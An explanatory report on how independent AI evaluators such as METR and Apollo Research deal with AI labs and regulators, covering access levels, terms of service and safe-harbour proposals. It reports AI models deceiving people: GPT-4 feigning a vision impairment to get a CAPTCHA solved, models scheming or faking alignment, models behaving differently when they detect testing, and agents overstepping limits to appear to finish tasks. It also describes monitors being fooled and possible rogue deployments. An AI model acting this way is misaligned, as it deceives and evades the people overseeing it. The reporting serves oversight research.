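# How Independent AI Safety Researchers and Advocacy Groups Deal with AI Labs and Regulators

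## Who are the independent groups, and why are labs stronger?

Independent AI safety researchers and advocacy groups work outside the large AI companies. They test those companies' models, check the companies' safety claims, or campaign to change what companies and governments do. Most of the organisations are small nonprofits. They deal mainly with frontier labs and with the governments that regulate those labs or are deciding whether to. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

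The lab is the stronger party in most of these dealings. Outsiders need the lab's permission to test a model before its release, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, from autumn 2026, found no law that requires labs to use an outside evaluator. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers do so but does not require it. Governments also get much of their information about the models from the companies that make them.

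### The parties

Independent evaluators test models and check labs' safety claims. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to see whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research tests for deception by building situations in which a model might gain by hiding what it is doing. Transluce makes tools for examining how models behave and why. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

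Research nonprofits are close to the evaluators, but they mostly choose their own problems. Redwood Research works on ways to control an AI system even if it is trying to get around its safeguards. Epoch AI collects data on the computing power, cost and performance of AI models, and much of the public debate about how fast AI is advancing draws on its figures.

Watchdogs and policy groups monitor AI companies and try to influence the law. The Midas Project tracks whether labs keep their published safety commitments. Encode, which began as a student organisation, lobbies for AI bills in the United States. The AI Now Institute in New York and the Ada Lovelace Institute in London publish research for policymakers, and both have tended to worry more about corporate power and present harms than about AI escaping human control. These groups mean different things by "safety" and are not natural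 allies on every question.

Other groups protest. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international agreement to halt the training of the most powerful models, and its volunteers hold lawful demonstrations. Stop AI, in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on building AI that is as capable as people or more so, and its members have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices.

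Legislatures write the rules, and regulators such as the European AI Office enforce them. Governments also have newer testing institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ technical staff who test models, largely by agreement with the labs, but neither institute can block a release.

### What each side holds

Labs are stronger first of all because they own the models that everyone else wants to examine. They decide which version of a model an evaluator sees and for how long. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, also told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He is a critic of the labs, but evaluators' accounts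 of their working conditions support his claim.

Labs also keep the training data, internal test results and incident reports that would settle many disputes. Each lab decides what to include in a system card, the report it publishes with a new model.

Labs also have more computing power. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025* (2026). No nonprofit has anything comparable, and METR relies on "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Tokens are the units of text that labs normally charge customers for.

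The labs' other advantages come from money. According to tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, the highest salary METR itself paid in 2024 was $243,560. That is good pay for a charity, but labs can also offer shares, which charities don't have. Legal budgets matter too. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers served subpoenas on several nonprofit critics, including Encode and the Midas Project, and answering a subpoena uses a far larger share of a small charity's resources than of OpenAI's. US law also puts charities at a disadvantage in politics, because they may not back candidates for office, while technology executives and investors may spend freely on elections.

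METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year) was then about $6 billion, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. That is a ratio of roughly 1 to 440. The gap has probably widened since, as Friar put OpenAI's figure for 2025 at more than $20 billion. Fortune (2026) reported, from one unnamed source, that the company projects over $280 billion for 2030.

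The ratio exaggerates the gap in one respect. A lab has to build and run its models out of its income, whereas METR exists to study them, so a comparison with OpenAI's spending on safety testing alone would be much closer. But OpenAI can move money into testing, lobbying or litigation when it sees a need. METR does not have that flexibility, because it spent $8.2 million in 2024 and about half of that went on pay.

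Outsiders' main asset is credibility. A lab's assurance that its own model is safe persuades few people who did not already trust the lab. People take an outsider's finding more seriously because the outsider has less to gain from it, which gives labs a reason to want outside evaluators. Outsiders also have expertise. NPR notes that third parties bring specialised knowledge and think of ways to probe a model that company staff may not. Those who have signed no agreement with a lab are free to say what they like about it. Some also have public support, or can try to raise it, and this influences politicians more than a technical report does.

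These assets are less secure than they look, partly because labs recruit from the same pool of experts. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the industry during their careers. Credibility is the one asset a lab cannot simply buy, because a group loses it when a lab pays for it, so METR accepts no funding from AI companies. But METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship" with the companies.

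### Incumbents, challengers and referees

Money only partly explains why outsiders so often accept the labs' terms. *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (Fligstein and McAdam, 2010) offers a more general sociological account. It defines a field as an arena in which organisations take one another into account when they act and share some understanding of what is at stake, who has power, and which moves are legitimate. Universities that compete for the same students form a field, as do the firms in a market and the challengers trying to displace them.

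Incumbents have disproportionate influence, and the field's rules and purposes tend to reflect their interests. Challengers have less influence and can usually describe a different way of running the field, but they seldom revolt openly. Fligstein and McAdam argue that most of the time challengers go along with the prevailing order, perhaps grudgingly, taking what it offers and waiting for an opening. On this view, an evaluator that accepts ten days to test a model when the work should take a month is behaving as challengers normally do, and we don't need to assume that anyone paid for its cooperation.

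Many fields also have governance units, which are internal bodies, such as trade associations and accreditors, that make sure members follow the rules. Fligstein and McAdam expect these units to side with incumbents whatever their official purpose. Goldstone and Useem (2012), summarising the theory, liken them to oil that reduces friction and deny that they are "levers for change". The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, fits this description well enough, but the AI Evaluator Forum does not because it belongs to the weaker side. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that lists minimum operating conditions for an evaluation and includes questions about conflicts of interest. If a lab ignores the standard, the only penalty is a line in the evaluator's disclosure.

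Fligstein and McAdam also propose that a field is more likely to become a hierarchy the more unequal its groups' resources are at the start, while groups of roughly equal size tend to form coalitions. A ratio of 1 to 440 suggests a hierarchy. But Fligstein and McAdam add that while a field is still forming and its rules are unsettled, a coalition of poorly funded groups with skilled leaders can beat richer rivals. AI evaluation looks like such a field. Evaluators told NPR that there were no standards for how they work with companies or for what goes into their reports.

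AI fits the scheme badly in two places. First, incumbents are not supposed to share the challengers' vision, but people who feared what AI might do founded some of these labs. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated aim of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. A group that left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as a company built around safety. The labs therefore talk about AI in the same terms as their critics, and many of their employees are sincere. Second, people on the two sides know each other. METR has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff, and that some of the people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. These friendships and former workplaces make it hard to tell incumbents and challengers apart, and harder to keep them apart.

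Governments are the other difficulty for Fligstein and McAdam's theory, which places the state outside the field, with formal authority to set its rules. In AI, governments make rules but also take part, negotiating with labs and helping to fund their critics. The UK's AI Security Institute partners with METR and donates to it, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help. In late September 2026, President Trump unveiled a document in which six technology companies promised voluntary safety measures, including work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR read it as a signal that no regulation would follow for now. Fligstein and McAdam could reply that they never treated the state as a single actor, since they describe states as dense collections of fields that are often in conflict. That reply is fair, but it leaves little basis for predicting which side a given agency will take.

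### Recognition, autonomy and influence

A group can be included in discussions without having power, so this report distinguishes recognition, autonomy and influence. Recognition means that labs, governments or the press treat a group as a party whose findings or views they must answer. Autonomy is the ability to choose questions, reach conclusions and publish them without anyone else's consent. Influence is a change in a lab's or government's decision that would not have happened without the group.

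SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had recognition but much less autonomy when OpenAI let it examine the Astra model before public release. They had agreed on five business days, although an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1. SecureBio cut back its plans and ended up with four days, according to NPR's report on its disclosure. Nothing in that account suggests the findings changed OpenAI's decision.

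Stop AI is in nearly the opposite position. It has no contract with a lab and no access to lose, so it can say whatever it wants. But OpenAI is still building the systems that Stop AI wants banned, and because labs see the group mainly as a security problem, it has little standing to make them explain themselves.

Influence without the other two is the hardest to document, because unrecognised groups rarely get the credit. The nearest case is METR's prototype for tying a developer's safeguards to measurements of what its models can do. METR reports that many developers have since adopted policies built on it. Each company writes, interprets and amends its own policy, and originating the idea gives METR no say in that. This is not a pure example, because METR does have recognition in other matters. It also rests on METR's own account, and the labs' adoption of the idea does not prove that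 they would have acted differently without METR.

Co-optation is an older name for recognition without power. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency that brought local interests into its work. In 1949 he defined co-optation as absorbing new elements into an organisation's leadership or policymaking "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz, 1964, *Philip Selznick*). Selznick allowed that those absorbed might gain real power and steer the organisation towards their own ends, as farm interests did with the Authority. Critics of AI labs usually mean the other outcome, in which outsiders share the work and lend their reputation while the lab keeps making the decisions. Motive is hard to prove, because a lab that invites an evaluator in may want cover, or may want someone to find the faults its own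 staff missed, and quite possibly both.

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public, is the corresponding danger on the government side. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. One of Stigler's examples was American trucking in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to lorries. Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks a payload of 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railway. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026)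 argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, the industry knows far more than its regulator, and a few firms hold most of the resources, and it names AI as a prime example. Stigler did not think industries always get everything they want. He observed that politics also gives "powerful outsiders" a say in an industry's decisions, and he cited the small communities that won television channels the broadcasters would not have chosen to give them. An evaluator with a few dozen staff lacks the votes those communities had and needs another way to gain influence.

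## What can outsiders study without a lab's permission?

Without a lab's permission, outsiders can study roughly what a customer can see. Anyone with an account can question a released model and study its answers. Some companies also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable hardware can download these and examine the model in depth. If a model's weights are not public, any study beyond questioning it requires the lab's consent, and the terms of service may forbid tests that any paying customer could run.

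### What each kind of access can establish

Questioning a public model costs little and has exposed many flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists examples including safeguards that fail in less widely used languages and a wide range of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. But researchers can't tell from a refusal whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or is only declining to show it. They also can't start this testing until the lab has decided to release the model.

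A lab can clear up the ambiguity about refusals by supplying a "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and by switching off the classifiers that screen prompts and answers. An evaluator can then estimate what the model would do for someone who got past the safeguards. The raw chain of thought, which the model writes out before it answers, can also show whether the model could not do a task or held back. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still classes all this as black-box access, because the evaluator cannot look at the model's internal workings.

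Grey-box access gives evaluators partial access to a model's internals. They may see log-probabilities, which express how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. They may also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples they choose. If a little fine-tuning brings out a dangerous skill, the model probably had it already and safety training was hiding it. White-box access adds full use of the model's activations (its internal states as it works) and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust it). Researchers can search the activations for signs of deception that never appear in the model's answers.

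Some questions are more about the company than the model, and outsiders can't answer them by querying the model. Knowing how much of the training data concerned dangerous biology helps an evaluator decide where to look for dangerous skills, and having the lab's full internal test reports lets them check whether its published results are misleading. In practice, labs share much less. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results, which was useful, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. Access to colleagues and internal systems is rarer still. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed one case, in which Anthropic had given Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research employee-level access. The embedded evaluations that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in 2026 would make such arrangements more common.

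Charnock and colleagues sort these possibilities into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Every level assumes at least 20 business days. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which was too short even for AL1. Charnock and colleagues think labs could offer AL2 now, but they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The definitions are not yet settled. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, uses the same three levels but moves the raw chain of thought from AL1 to AL2.

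### How thin access misleads

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and the runs are independent. An evaluator with time for 300 runs has a 0.999^300, or about 74%, chance of never seeing the failure. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes roughly 3,000 runs, and with 5,000 runs the chance of missing it drops to about 0.7%. If a million customers each run the same task once, the model will fail about 1,000 times.

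The same 300 runs can also exaggerate the danger. In the 26% of cases where the evaluator sees a failure, the lowest rate it can observe is 1 in 300, more than three times the true figure, and it may have no time left to repeat the test. Charnock and colleagues argue more generally that limited access causes evaluators to miss some dangerous capabilities (false negatives) and to overestimate others (false positives) because they lack the time or context to check a surprising result. A lab worried about unfair headlines therefore has its own reason to give evaluators more time.

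Deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time. In the simplest case, where a failure depends on a single word, an evaluator who can see the model's log-probabilities can read off the chance of that word instead of estimating it from thousands of sampled answers.

These calculations rest on the increasingly weak assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of the o3 model. When they removed passages where the model speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Nobody could have run this experiment through the ordinary product, because customers cannot edit a model's reasoning in this way.

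Reading the chain of thought doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. Repeating a test would not help once the model has recognised it. Apollo Research therefore wants labs to give outside evaluators the same access as their internal evaluators, unless the lab can show that access is unnecessary. Apollo earns its income from evaluations and would benefit from that rule, but part of its evidence comes from Anthropic's published work.

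### What the terms of service forbid

Labs write their terms of service to stop malicious users, but the terms also restrict researchers. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited jailbreaking and much of the other research that had exposed flaws. The terms let a company sue researchers, or close their accounts without giving a reason. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. This makes it hard to judge how common or justified the suspensions were.

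The paper does describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author. He found that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account. In its terms, Midjourney warned users that if their copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and the rules had a larger effect on what researchers chose to study. Researchers waited for somebody else to go first, picked milder tests, or shared their results only with close contacts. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some may fear hurting their chances of getting a job at the labs. This evidence is informal and comes only from people who went ahead with safety research.

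Two American statutes add to the worry. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorisation, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them against people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the computer fraud law. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for finding software flaws, points out in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

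Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office to exempt work on AI trustworthiness from Section 1201. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) supported the request, arguing that fear of legal action was already holding research back and that the Office had never required lawsuits as proof of harm when it considered related exemptions. The Office refused the exemption that October, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, found that the harms came from companies' control of their platforms, not from Section 1201.

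In its refusal, the Copyright Office also clarified that common techniques for this research do not violate Section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The copyright threat is therefore smaller than many researchers feared. Companies can still close researchers' accounts, though, and Perlmutter suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with the issue.

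### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues want companies to give up part of that power voluntarily. They propose a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat the research as authorised under the computer fraud law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms of use that prohibited it. The company could not be the only one to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

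Under the technical safe harbour, the company would promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, to offer a transparent appeal, and to reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to limit research because the findings might hurt its interests. Researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and leave other people's data alone.

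A criminal could claim to be a researcher, so the proposal bases protection on a later review of each person's conduct. Anyone who broke the law or the reporting rules would lose the protection. This works reasonably well for lawsuits, which come after the event anyway. Account suspensions are harder because a lab that sees someone extracting instructions for a weapon cannot wait for a review. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse by those they approve.

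More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024. The labs offered less support. OpenAI saw an early draft and widened its existing safe harbour to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but left the boundaries somewhat unclear. Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours for conventional security research, but each kept sole discretion over who was acting in good faith, so researchers could not be sure they would be protected.

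Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection. It has several of the same authors and uses the same review of company policies, so it is not an independent check. It also notes that many AI companies promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

HackerOne (2026) has since launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action and to support researchers if somebody else sues over authorised work. CyberScoop's report names no frontier lab among the adopters and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as controlling outside research more tightly through their own programmes. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, researchers must not reveal a vulnerability without notice from the company, although Anthropic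 supports their right to publish and says it only wants to coordinate the timing. OpenAI is therefore the only frontier lab that has clearly adopted part of the proposal, and that part falls within the legal half.

Researchers who are protected from punishment may still not know where to report the flaws they find. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, raised this problem at an October 2024 workshop that the blog Freedom to Tinker summarised. Software testers have settled rules on whom to tell and when, but when Carlini found AI flaws, he wrote a paper and put it online. If other companies had built products on the flawed model, he had no clear way of knowing which of them to warn. At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, presented a scheme for coordinated flaw disclosure. It includes a process for settling disputes, which AI needs more than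 ordinary software does because a lab and a researcher may disagree about whether a biased answer is a flaw.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, supports a safe harbour and proposes a system for sending reports of a model's flaws to everyone affected. If an image model readily produces sexual images of children, for example, the suppliers of its training data should check for real abuse images, and companies with apps built on the model should check their own products. Jailbreaks that work on one company's model also tend to work on others. Because the developer would no longer be the only party to receive a report, it would find it harder to withhold one.

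### What companies say about external testing

The Future of Life Institute surveyed companies on these points twice in 2025. In the answers it published in July, OpenAI reported more than two weeks of outside testing before release, Zhipu AI reported more than three, and xAI said it had commissioned none. The table shows what the institute compiled late in the year from survey answers and company documents.

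| Company and model | Deepest access for outside testers | Longest continuous access | Publication of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release snapshots | Not stated | After company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 | Pre-release findings need approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Safety filters switched off | Over 3 weeks, at most 5 | Company staff write the reports |
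| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model | Over 5 weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model | Not stated | Without approval after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Charnock and colleagues, working from public information, found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, or four weeks. OpenAI's longest test was shorter than that, and Google DeepMind's may or may not have reached it. xAI claimed over five weeks but did not name its testers, so nobody outside can check. None of the companies reported giving testers access to a model's internals. Google DeepMind and xAI also capped the number of queries, though at a higher level than for ordinary customers, and a cap makes testers less likely to catch rare failures.

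The blanks for Meta and DeepSeek are partly misleading. In July 2025, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI were all publishing the weights of their frontier models, so outsiders could study those models more deeply than any evaluator could study GPT-5, though only after release. Longpre and colleagues noted that researchers liked Meta's Llama models because they could run them on their own machines, without an account that could be suspended. Meta's licence allowed it to withdraw permission, but it could not disable copies that people had already downloaded.

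Anthropic and OpenAI also gave safety researchers free credit to query their models, generally up to $1,000 each. The Future of Life Institute found no such support at Meta, DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI, while Google DeepMind provided mentors for a research training programme. The credit came with the standard usage policies, so a researcher who accepted it could still lose their account for trying a jailbreak. Longpre and colleagues add that applicants to access programmes sometimes heard nothing back, and that many people thought applicants did better if they knew someone at OpenAI.

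### Why labs limit access

Labs have serious reasons for limiting outsiders' access. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design that the company had kept secret. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and criminals could exploit leaked notes on a classifier's weak points. Evaluators who work for several labs may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Hurel and colleagues add that state-backed hackers might attack an evaluator to reach the lab it works with.

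Access also takes staff time, because someone at the lab has to set up the safeguards and supervise the work. A month of testing may delay a release, and if the model changes during that month, the evaluators will have tested a version that the public never gets.

Most of the proposed answers come from other industries. A lab can let evaluators work through an interface that keeps the weights on its own servers, give them temporary accounts that expire automatically, and log what they do. For the most sensitive material, it can use supervised rooms on its own premises. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one staff member to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards such as AEF-1 to spend less time negotiating terms. Hurel and colleagues cover security in more detail. They group controls by the risk they address, such as model theft or stolen login details, and say whether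 the lab, the evaluator or both should be responsible for each.

Google supported Hurel and colleagues' project, but people from METR and Apollo Research also took part. The report argues for wider access under tighter controls. Its severity ratings are only indicative, and it acknowledges that the risks publicly identified so far may not match the potential ones. Some of the technical remedies aren't ready. Secure enclaves, sealed computing environments that would let each side keep its secrets from the other, still require everyone to be online at the same time.

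Labs already use non-disclosure agreements to protect details such as a model's design. Of the possible safeguards, these agreements are the most burdensome for outsiders, because they can also stop a researcher from publishing results that embarrass the lab. A researcher who won't sign one can still test the public product, unless the lab closes their account, and publish the results.

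## How did small evaluators gain recognition?

In April 2026 METR had about 30 staff, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile. By then AI companies were competing for better scores on METR's best-known chart. Three years earlier METR had been a team inside another nonprofit and tested models on terms it did not control.

### From ARC Evals to METR

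ARC Evals was a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let ARC test several early versions. ARC examined whether the model could acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new obstacles, abilities that ARC Evals later called "autonomous replication and adaptation". In the best-known episode, the model claimed to have a vision impairment to get a worker on the gig platform TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it. ARC found in preliminary experiments that these versions were ineffective at replicating on their own.

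OpenAI described the test in GPT-4's system card, which gave ARC a far larger audience than it could have reached by itself. OpenAI also reported there that ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. It wrote that ARC would have to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could make a reliable judgment.

ARC Evals also tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. That September it announced that it would leave ARC, and in December it became METR, an independent nonprofit.

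METR soon had a reputation for more access to AI models than it actually had. In 2024 the blog AI Lab Watch complained that many people in AI safety thought METR routinely tested models before release, when it seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. According to the blog, OpenAI and Anthropic were using no outside evaluators to test for dangerous capabilities before release. It said Google DeepMind had shared two Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), but had left the safety training in and did not allow fine-tuning.

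Labs hired outside experts as red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour from a model. AI Lab Watch thought this was a poor substitute for working with evaluators, because a red-teamer might spend ten hours with a model, while an evaluator brings test suites that took perhaps 10,000 hours to build. Anthropic said that working with METR had required "significant science and engineering support" from its own staff. AI Lab Watch could not see why ordinary access to a model should need so much help, though it accepted that early access makes leaks more likely.

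Some of METR's early recognition rested on a misunderstanding. On 30 May 2024 its co-founder, Beth Barnes, posted a clarification that METR had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude or provided meaningful oversight of either. The tests were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to share its findings outside the labs, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect a release.

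### A number that anyone could quote

METR became known outside AI safety for the time horizon, a measurement it introduced in 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In a 2024 talk, *METR Updates & Research Directions*, Barnes said METR wanted an evaluation where a higher number meant a more dangerous model and a particular value would show when a developer needed safeguards. The time horizon meets part of that goal.

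To calculate a model's time horizon, METR pays software experts to do tasks such as debugging code, setting up servers and training small AI models, and records how long they take. It then has AI agents try the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time humans needed, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%. If a model completes nine in ten of the ten-minute tasks, half of the one-hour tasks and very few of the eight-hour tasks, its time horizon is one hour. The figure measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs, and the model still has a 50% chance of failing a task of that length.

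METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. The Star reports that the doubling time has fallen to three or four months with the newer models. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four increases the horizon's annual growth from about 3.3-fold to 8-fold.

People who could not have followed a technical evaluation could repeat METR's result because it was expressed in hours of human work. That measure is familiar, and it allows comparisons between models released years apart. A minister learns little from hearing that a model scored 91% on a coding exam, and exams stop being useful once every model does well on them. METR's chart also compared rival companies' models on a scale that none of those companies had designed. METR could measure a model after release without waiting for a lab's invitation, so every major launch gave investors and journalists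 a reason to look at its work again.

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford told the New York Times that the time-horizon evaluations had been "hugely influential" and had reached audiences well beyond Silicon Valley. They also reached governments. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, describes METR's time-horizon chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of research on AI's capabilities and risks.

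Many people have drawn conclusions from the chart that it can't support. The tasks cover only programming and AI research, so the results don't show how many jobs AI could take over or whether it might escape human control. MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The AI researcher Nathan Witkin went further in January 2026, arguing that methodological flaws left the evaluation "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". His criticism circulated widely, but METR kept its standing.

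METR's time-horizon measure has also reached a limit. In May 2026, METR said on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It had just added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it put at 16 hours or more. METR can still say that the best models are beyond the range it can measure reliably, but it has too few very long tasks to rank them reliably or to distinguish a model that manages 20 hours of work from one that manages 60.

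### Apollo's entries in system cards

Apollo Research gained its standing through the labs' publications. It specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo's *A Science of Scheming* lists 16 system cards that include an Apollo assessment, from GPT-4o in August 2024 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Twelve are from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one from Meta.

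Some of the findings were unwelcome. Apollo reported that o1-preview had sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims during testing. An early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any frontier model Apollo had previously studied. Meta's Muse Spark showed the highest rate of awareness that it was being tested. Other findings were milder, and several were only that a new model posed no substantially greater risk than earlier ones. That comparison is useful, but it would also hold for a series of models that were all somewhat dangerous.

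Apollo also published work outside system cards. In December 2024, on the same day as its assessment of o1, it released a study of six frontier models and found that several could scheme when strongly nudged towards a goal. The study let Apollo compare companies under its own name.

In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The refusal still mattered somewhat because readers had come to expect a verdict from Apollo.

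### The Frontier Risk Report

By 2026 METR was assessing whole companies as well as single models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the AI agents each company used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what their models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving.

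METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR tested agents' capabilities with benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents finished some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent.

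The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent doing something egregious to gain long-term power.

A model's opportunity to misbehave depended on monitoring. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, much as they can read a model's chain of thought.

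METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make it highly robust, so a determined company could have found it and shut it down. METR expected that ability to become less certain within months.

The four companies could not veto the public report, as some had been able to do with METR's earlier work. But until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the project without METR revealing that it had left. The companies could also remove non-public details, and METR reported a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, so readers can learn a good deal about the industry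 from the report, but not which company was the most careless.

Advocacy groups quickly used the report. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cited it to argue that Congress should require outside evaluation.

### The Hugging Face investigation

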